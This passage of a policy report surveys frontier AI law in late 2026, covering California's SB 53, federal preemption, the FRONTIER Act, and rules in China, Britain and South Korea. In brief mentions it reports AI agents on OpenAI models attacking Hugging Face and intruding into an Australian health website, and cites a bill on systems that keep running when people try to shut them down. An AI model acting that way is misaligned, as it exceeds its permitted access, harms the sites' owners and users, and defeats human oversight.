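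The statute puts some limit on vagueness. A framework that left out one of the ten topics wouldn't comply, and the attorney general could sue. But a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the legislature considered a stricter requirement. An earlier version required a protocol that described "in specific detail" how the developer tested for catastrophic risk, but the September 2025 amendments removed those words. Keeping them would have made it harder to escape liability by promising less, and their removal seems to me the most consequential edit in the bill's history.

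The size of the penalty is a smaller problem, though it weakens the incentive to comply. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million. The EU's cap for a company of about that size is €15 million. California's cap applies to each violation, so repeated breaches could cost more, but the statute doesn't specify how to count violations. A company that skips a promised test on five models could plausibly have committed one violation or five.

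### What outsiders can see of the first year

Frameworks and transparency reports are the only parts of SB 53 compliance that the public can check directly. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. This is consistent with SB 53 having an effect, but the European deadline fell in the same year and may also explain the change.

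California's public records law exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports to the state. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports. A low number of incidents could mean that companies had few accidents, that their accidents fell outside the narrow definition, or that they didn't report them. With so few companies covered, readers also won't learn much about any one of them from the anonymised totals.

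Enforcement would be easier to see, because the attorney general, who alone can collect a penalty, must bring a civil action to do so. A researcher or campaign group that thinks a company has broken its framework can publish the allegation or complain to the attorney general, who has no duty to act. The Office of Emergency Services also accepts incident reports from the public, but the statute requires it to review only those from developers.

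### Do only modest laws pass?

CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed and that modest ones mirroring industry practice became law. The record in California and New York largely supports this. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledged that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, which the bill then made mandatory. Before passing SB 53, legislators also removed an audit requirement that would have started in 2030.

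Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with its audit requirement intact, but the governor objected in each case. This suggests that the obstacle to stronger bills was less a lack of votes than the preferences of two governors, and possibly the companies' influence on them. With so few cases, a different governor in either state could have changed the pattern.

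Illinois is the main counterexample to the general move towards narrower disclosure duties that CSIS describes. It took California's text and made it stricter, with audits, a faster deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. The audits go beyond what most companies were already doing, since seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero even for internal audit. CSIS knew that Illinois had kept its audit requirement, but its description is a fair reading only of California and New York.

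Timing may have helped the Illinois bill. The legislature finished with it in late May 2026, weeks after Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. CSIS documents how that changed attitudes in the White House, but we can only guess whether it also swayed Illinois legislators.

States have required developers to document and disclose information, report accidents and, in Illinois, undergo audits. No state in CSIS's comparison has required developers to withhold a dangerous model or to be able to shut one down. Those requirements would have let a state overrule a company's decision about its own product, and every attempt to enact them has failed.

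As of June 2026, CSIS listed two more bills, Massachusetts' S. 2630, which follows California closely, and Michigan's H.B. 4668. Michigan's bill is stricter in that it would require outside audits and cover much cheaper models, with a threshold of $5 million in compute costs for developers who had spent $100 million over the previous year. It is looser in that it would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS notes that legislators might still remove or soften the audit requirement. If the bill passes with that requirement intact, Illinois will be less of an exception in requiring audits.

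## What is the US federal government doing?

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, and the California, New York and Illinois laws still stand. President Trump has tried for a year to stop states from regulating AI developers. His administration has also dealt with the developers directly, through testing agreements, an export-control order, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry and a voluntary accord.

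### The attempts to override state laws

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, and agencies can sometimes do it with rules that a statute authorises. An executive order can't preempt state law by itself.

In 2025, a budget bill before Congress contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* reports that by December, Congress had failed at least twice to enact a moratorium.

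Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge states' AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI rules ineligible for federal broadband money that is not for building networks. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He seems to be right about the order itself. The task force can ask a court to strike down a state law, but the court needs grounds in the Constitution or a federal statute.

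On 20 March 2026, the administration asked Congress to pass that statute. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers over data centres, and control of their own use of AI.

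The White House also opposes creating a new federal body to write AI rules. On frontier models, it asks only that national security agencies understand what the models can do and plan for the dangers, including by consulting developers. The recommendations include nothing like a requirement to publish a safety framework or report incidents, so Congress could follow them in full and leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. A Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn, published two days earlier, mostly shared these priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

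In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. In July, the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

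The administration also pressured individual states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). In Colorado, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a broad AI law, and the state replaced it with a milder one before any court ruled. This suggests that a letter or a lawsuit can weaken state regulation even without federal preemption. But the pressure did not stop Illinois, whose governor signed the strictest of the three frontier laws in July.

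On 1 July the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal rules impliedly preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Under implied preemption, a court can find that a state law conflicts with federal law even though Congress never expressly displaced it. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. The FTC's argument would be especially hard to apply to California's SB 53, because there is no federal law on catastrophic AI risk for it to conflict with.

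### The position in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. On 19 November, Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. She had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

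Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. A Democratic bill would still need some Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. It would also need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to reach the two-thirds in each house that overrides a veto. Trump wants a national standard that stops states from setting stricter rules, which a federal floor would allow.

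### One national rule or state experiments?

The White House's main argument is that AI development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. This is reasonable for frontier models, because a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one large state's rule can become the rule for people who can't vote there.

Industry argues for federal preemption of state AI laws on the basis of cost. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said states might define AI products differently and smaller businesses might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion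 of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the total depends heavily on CCIA's own assumptions.

The cost argument is weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only three states have frontier laws. These laws share much of their text, and their main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so they barely affect small businesses. Their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a developer can meet all of them by meeting the shortest.

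Supporters of letting states continue to regulate AI argue that Congress has not acted and that different state laws show which rules work. CSIS calls the states laboratories of democracy and thinks their experiments should inform a federal law. But Illinois's audit requirement, the best experiment so far, doesn't start until January 2028, so a preemption law passed next year could end it before it produces any evidence.

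The two sides' positions on frontier AI are closer than their slogans suggest. Fiefia told the same panel as Schruers that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Butler would accept a national law that matched the strongest state protections. Schruers said he wanted a harmonised national approach and that preemption was not a goal in itself. The two sides mainly disagree about how strict the national rule should be and whether states may exceed it.

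A floor has practical problems too. Suppose a state gives developers 24 hours to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in the federal law, but covers fewer kinds of incident. Companies would probably ask a court to decide whether the state's rule counts as "more protective", and might have to follow both rules while they waited.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as the states. It has three tiers, and each higher tier also carries the duties of the tiers below:

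- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also have a licensed outside organisation assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

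The bill would fix several weaknesses of SB 53. Its spending test would cover a company that spends billions on AI but earns little, as long as its revenue over three years exceeds $50 million. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, making it harder for a developer to protect itself by promising very little. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

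The definition of an incident is also broader. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Loss of control could cover the attack on Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI models.

One weakness is that the department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to change the law.

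The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". No state has enacted a similar power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could get a hearing, with a decision within 30 days, but generally could not go to court until the order became final. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully defied one could go to prison.

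In return, developers would get preemption, meaning states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on them concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" could be read as protecting laws already in force, but Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the clause is aimed at. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no time limit on preemption. Fiefia complained at the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", an objection that applies even more to a permanent ban. State attorneys general could still choose to receive incident reports and sue developers under the federal law.

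The sponsors defended this bargain in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). At the time, Trahan praised the bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard". Her November outline would no longer use that standard to limit the states, which may explain why Obernolte has not signed on. According to Lau and colleagues, her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

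### The other bills

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but they will need new numbers and new committee referrals. These are the main frontier bills that were alive in early December:

| Bill | Sponsors | Main duty or power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Publish frameworks, undergo audits and report incidents; emergency orders | House Energy and Commerce; House Science, Space, and Technology |
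| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Keep the ability to shut down a system; government can order a shutdown | House Homeland Security |
| American AI Security Act | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Submit models for government review before release | House Energy and Commerce; House Intelligence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | No release of superintelligence; pause advanced development until a federal agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |
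| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran (R) | Report to the Secretary of Commerce | House bill; published text leaves the committee blank |

According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill was referred to the two committees on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* is a separate proposal on one of the same subjects, and H.R. 8094 covers only what developers disclose about their models.

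Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and he wants Congress to pass it before January. The bill might not have covered that attack, which began in a test with an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The idea behind the bill has also failed in the states since Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

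The American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring a licence. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each new or substantially modified model before release. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

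Sanders and Casar's bill would go much further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Some models already help with AI research, so the bill's reach would depend on how many of these criteria a model had to meet and how a regulator interpreted them. The law firm also lists proposals to make companies liable when their AI agents hack someone. It expects the new majorities to push for frontier AI legislation but thinks divided government makes the timing uncertain.

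### Acting without a statute

In spring 2026 the White House briefly considered requiring a government check of AI models before release. CSIS links this to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, said publicly that future models might have to be "proven safe" before release.

Trump's executive order of 2 June established a voluntary scheme. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk. The order expressly rules out using the scheme as a mandatory licence.

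The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of the testing. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Meta is not on that list. The agreements let government experts look for dangers that a company missed, but they do not give CAISI the power to block a release.

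On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government issued an export-control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States. An AI company does not normally know its users' citizenship, so it would struggle to obey such a directive without suspending the model for everyone. The suspension did not last long, and on 1 September 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026) reported a new version.

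This directive had a more immediate effect on a frontier model than any law described so far. It also shows the drawbacks of acting without a frontier statute. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they are a poor fit for a model that might be just as dangerous in an American's hands. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Under the Act, the June directive might still have been lawful if the government had justified it by foreign access alone.

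The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies under its existing powers. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have been its original cause. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, so it could pursue a company that misled customers about safety. It would have a harder time punishing a company that was open about its reckless behavior.

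### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the administration's broadest agreement with developers. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. Trump promised to name an official to oversee the accord. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) described it as self-policing.

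Nobody can enforce the accord in court because it is a voluntary pledge, with no statute or binding contract behind it. Trump called it "morally binding," which implies that it is not legally binding. The FTC could still bring a deception case against a company that lied to the public about keeping the pledge, but not for breaking the pledge itself.

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Officials have since met the signatories, but in early December the deadlines for hiring auditors and setting minimum standards had not yet passed.

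State law might make parts of the accord legally enforceable. If a large developer writes the accord's controls into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California's attorney general could sue the developer for ignoring them. A federal law that preempted SB 53 would remove that possibility unless the new law imposed a similar duty, as the FRONTIER Act does.

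## What rules are other countries writing?

South Korea has a law in force that singles out frontier models by their training compute, while China, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Brazil do not. China has the most binding rules, but they mostly depend on what a service does and who can use it, so the same requirements can apply to a weak model and a frontier model. The United Kingdom tests frontier models before release, but no law entitles it to do so.

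### China: approval before launch

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This covers almost any general chatbot open to the public.

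The company first tests the service itself. TC260-003, a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, set the method in February 2024, and a national standard replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, a company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, plus at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in that second set. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions that it should answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

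The company then sends its results, test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for annotating training data to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them before the national office does. Officials call this a filing, but it works much like a licence because a company can't open such a service to the public without it. No American or European law in force requires a frontier developer to get approval before release.

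However, the licence mainly concerns content. The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of privacy. None specifically covers a model that helps design a pathogen or escapes its developer's control. Article 2 also exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore run a frontier model internally for months without filing anything under these rules.

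Four other instruments add to the filing system:

- **Labelling rules**, binding since 1 September 2025. Providers must put a visible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and flag content that seems to be AI-generated.
- **Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law**, in force since 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethics rules and strengthening the monitoring of risks. It puts AI into a national statute but gives developers no specific duties. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the gravest breaches of general network security duties to 10 million yuan.
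- **Ethics review measures**, issued on 20 March 2026. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review the work, with outside experts for some high-risk activities.
- **The AI Safety Governance Framework**, which is voluntary. The standards committee published version 2.0 in September 2025. It covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

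The Chinese document closest in subject matter to a Western safety framework is voluntary for companies. The ethics measures might partly fill this gap, because they can apply to research before there is a product. But Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* describes the activities that need expert review as those that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, which is a different concern from catastrophic risk.

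The newest binding rules, on human-like services, also concern emotions. Five agencies led by the CAC issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), they cover systems that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interaction with users. These services can't generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotions or promote harmful habits. The rules also set design requirements and ban some services. Providers are liable if they don't comply, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

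These rules can apply to a small companion app built on an old model, but probably don't apply to a frontier model that only writes software. They show that Beijing can regulate a specific harm quickly, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle a model that could carry out cyberattacks by itself.

### Britain: testing by agreement

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. It is a directorate of the science ministry, not a regulator. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the companies' goodwill.

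A developer agrees to give AISI early access to a model. AISI's researchers test it and tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to do about it. In November 2024, for example, AISI and its American counterpart published their tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covered its biological and cyber capabilities, its skill at software and AI development, and how well its safeguards held up. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. Developers probably cooperate in part because they get expert testing without giving up control of the launch.

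The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. AISI's head start over the European Commission on Claude Mythos Preview is only weak evidence for the voluntary approach, because the Commission couldn't yet enforce the AI Act.

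AISI's access to frontier models also depends on the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using frontier models. By 12 October AISI had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British statute might not have prevented the interruption, because American companies would still have had to obey their own government. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company in a similar dispute might then have to withdraw from the British market.

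The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, because anyone can download their trained parameters. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Both models are Chinese, so AISI can learn a good deal about some Chinese developers' models without an agreement. But it can only test these models after release, when the developer can no longer recall them.

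### Why Britain has no frontier AI bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the planned bill would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and moved AISI out of the ministry to become an arm's-length body. Neither Keir Starmer's government nor that of his successor, Andy Burnham, has introduced the bill.

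Ministers mainly argue that Britain should regulate AI according to how people use it, through the regulators that already oversee each sector. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI. The government also wants Britain to be Europe's leading destination for AI investment. In August Narayan said ministers cared more about safe outcomes than about any particular mechanism, and would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements stopped working.

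Regulating AI by how it is used is reasonable for a hiring tool or a medical device, but it works badly for a frontier model that causes harm during testing, because nobody is using it in a regulated sector yet. The Joint Committee on Human Rights made a similar objection on 14 September in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee wrote that British law mostly applies once someone deploys a system, and that regulators cannot test a system before release or prevent its release.

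The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a bill much broader than a frontier AI law. The bill would grade AI systems by risk, require prior approval for some high-risk ones, and create a single AI regulator. The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrates on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. A government could adopt most of its recommendations and still barely address biological weapons or loss of control.

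A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, addressed the problem more directly. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of powers to access models, stop a deployment or require incident reports. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that, under the proposal, a new regulator separate from AISI could pause high-risk training and prohibit a release. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable. Keeping the two bodies separate seems sensible to me, since companies may share less with testers who can also punish them.

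Neither report has produced a bill. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the government had made no commitments by the deadline for answering the human rights committee. On 30 November, Burnham warned Parliament's Liaison Committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked companies to be transparent, offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, and announced a cabinet committee on AI. He emphasized an international agreement most. Two weeks earlier, the business committee had warned that pursuing one must not delay safeguards at home.

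Judging by what ministers have said and done, the most likely explanation for the delay is that the voluntary system already gives them early warning about new models, while a bill could reduce investment and goodwill from the companies. This would also explain why the incidents of July 2026 didn't change their position, since AISI kept its access afterwards, apart from the interruption that Washington caused.

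Two bills before Parliament touch on frontier AI. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban systems that could seriously damage national security by getting round or disabling the authorities. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted it and that Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, introduced it in September. It is a private member's bill without government backing, and such bills rarely become law.

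The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has a better chance of becoming law because it is a government bill. It updates security rules for essential services such as energy and health. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents, with detailed rules to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Commentators disagree about the new clause's scope. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, with near misses reported voluntarily if at all. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have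 to write to her. Even on Smith's reading, the clause wouldn't require developers to publish safety frameworks. The government rejected Lord Clement-Jones's proposal for a "kill switch", arguing that blocking models in Britain would not stop others from building or misusing them elsewhere (TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*).

### South Korea: a frontier law with small fines

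South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers generative AI, "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields such as healthcare, and "high-performance" AI, its term for frontier models. The Ministry of Science and ICT set the threshold for high-performance AI at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. California uses the same figure.

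Under the safety duties in Article 32, a company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of the system. It must also run a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and report to the ministry on how it has met these duties. Cooley adds that the company may have to take measures to protect users. A frontier model used in a hospital could also count as high-impact AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that both sets of requirements would then apply.

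The penalties are tiny relative to the size of the companies. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, compared with $1 million per violation in California. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea’s Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users that a service runs on AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea, and defying an order from the minister to stop or correct a violation. Breaking Article 32 isn't one of them, so a company that did no risk assessment could be fined only if it then defied an order. The order could matter more than the fine, because the minister can tell a company to suspend the offending activity.

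Enforcement has barely begun. Companies asked the ministry to suspend the duties altogether. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reports that the ministry refused but promised flexible enforcement and a grace period on fines. The grace period lasts at least a year, until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Officials may extend it, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

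Asia News Network says the government will not investigate or impose sanctions during the grace period, but the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, says the ministry can still act in exceptional cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. Under either account, a company that skipped its risk assessment in 2026 faced little risk of a penalty.

The law also applies to foreign developers. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reports that large foreign companies such as OpenAI and Google must name someone in South Korea to deal with the authorities. This gives the ministry a local contact for its orders, a practical advantage over Britain, where no frontier AI law lets a regulator issue orders.

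### Japan, India, Brazil and Australia

**Japan** passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act directs companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, then give guidance. It has no fines and no compute threshold. The government's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business give developers more detailed advice.

**India** chose not to write a general AI law. Its AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, are voluntary and rely on existing statutes. Its amended internet rules are binding and, since February 2026, have required labels on realistic AI-generated audio and video and quick removal of unlawful material. Neither the guidelines nor the rules have a separate category for frontier models.

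**Brazil** has a more ambitious proposal, Bill 2338/2023. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the lower house had not voted on it by the start of 2026. The Senate's version follows the EU in grading AI systems by risk. It also sets extra duties for general-purpose systems that pose systemic risk and allows fines of up to 50 million reais per violation.

**Australia** has moved furthest towards a new frontier law. On 10 November 2026, its government announced that it would legislate duties for all frontier AI companies operating there. Companies would have to publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly, and a new regulator would enforce these duties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft bill, threshold or start date yet. On the day of the announcement,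 the government also released the findings of a review into an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian health website. The incident is therefore a plausible cause of the announcement, and a much more visible one than any safety index.

### One developer in Beijing, London and Seoul

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model trains a new version on 50 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. By the usual estimate, this takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the Korean threshold. The developer then wants to offer a public chatbot that uses the new model in all three countries.

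| | Beijing | London | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government receives | Security assessment, test questions, blocked keywords and data-annotation rules | Nothing by law; access for AISI if the developer agrees | Results of its risk assessment and safety measures |
| What users see | Labels on AI-generated content; the model's name and filing number | No general AI label | Notice that the service uses AI; labels on generated content |
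| What happens if the developer refuses | It can't launch | Nothing, though AISI loses access | An order to comply, then a fine of up to 30 million won; both mostly on hold during the grace period |

If thieves copied the model's weights, general laws on hacking and privacy would mostly govern what the developer had to do. China requires network operators to report sufficiently serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. South Korea gives online service providers 24 hours to report a hack. In Britain the developer would have 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator, but only if the thieves also took personal data and this put people at risk. If they took only the weights, the developer might not have to report the theft to anyone.

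Unlike California, none of the three countries requires developers to publish a safety framework or the results of their risk assessments. The CAC lists the services that have completed the filing but does not publish their security assessments. A Chinese company may therefore have given its regulator hundreds of pages that outside graders never see, although those pages would mostly cover content and include little about catastrophic risk.

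## What have governments agreed internationally?

No international body can fine an AI developer or stop it from releasing a model. Governments have agreed on company pledges, a questionnaire, several sources of scientific advice and one treaty, which binds states and not companies. The pledges companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 have the most visible connection to law, because the EU and California later required the safety frameworks they had promised.

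### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments just before the AI Seoul Summit opened on 21 May 2024. The sixteen signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024). The Chinese developer Zhipu AI also signed, but China's government did not join the separate declaration by world leaders at the summit, whose text is in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

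Each company promised to publish a framework explaining when it would consider a severe risk intolerable, how it would keep risks below that level, and what it would do if it couldn't. In the extreme case, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model at all". The companies also promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect unreleased model weights, and to encourage outsiders to report flaws. They could withhold details that would create security risks or reveal sensitive commercial information.

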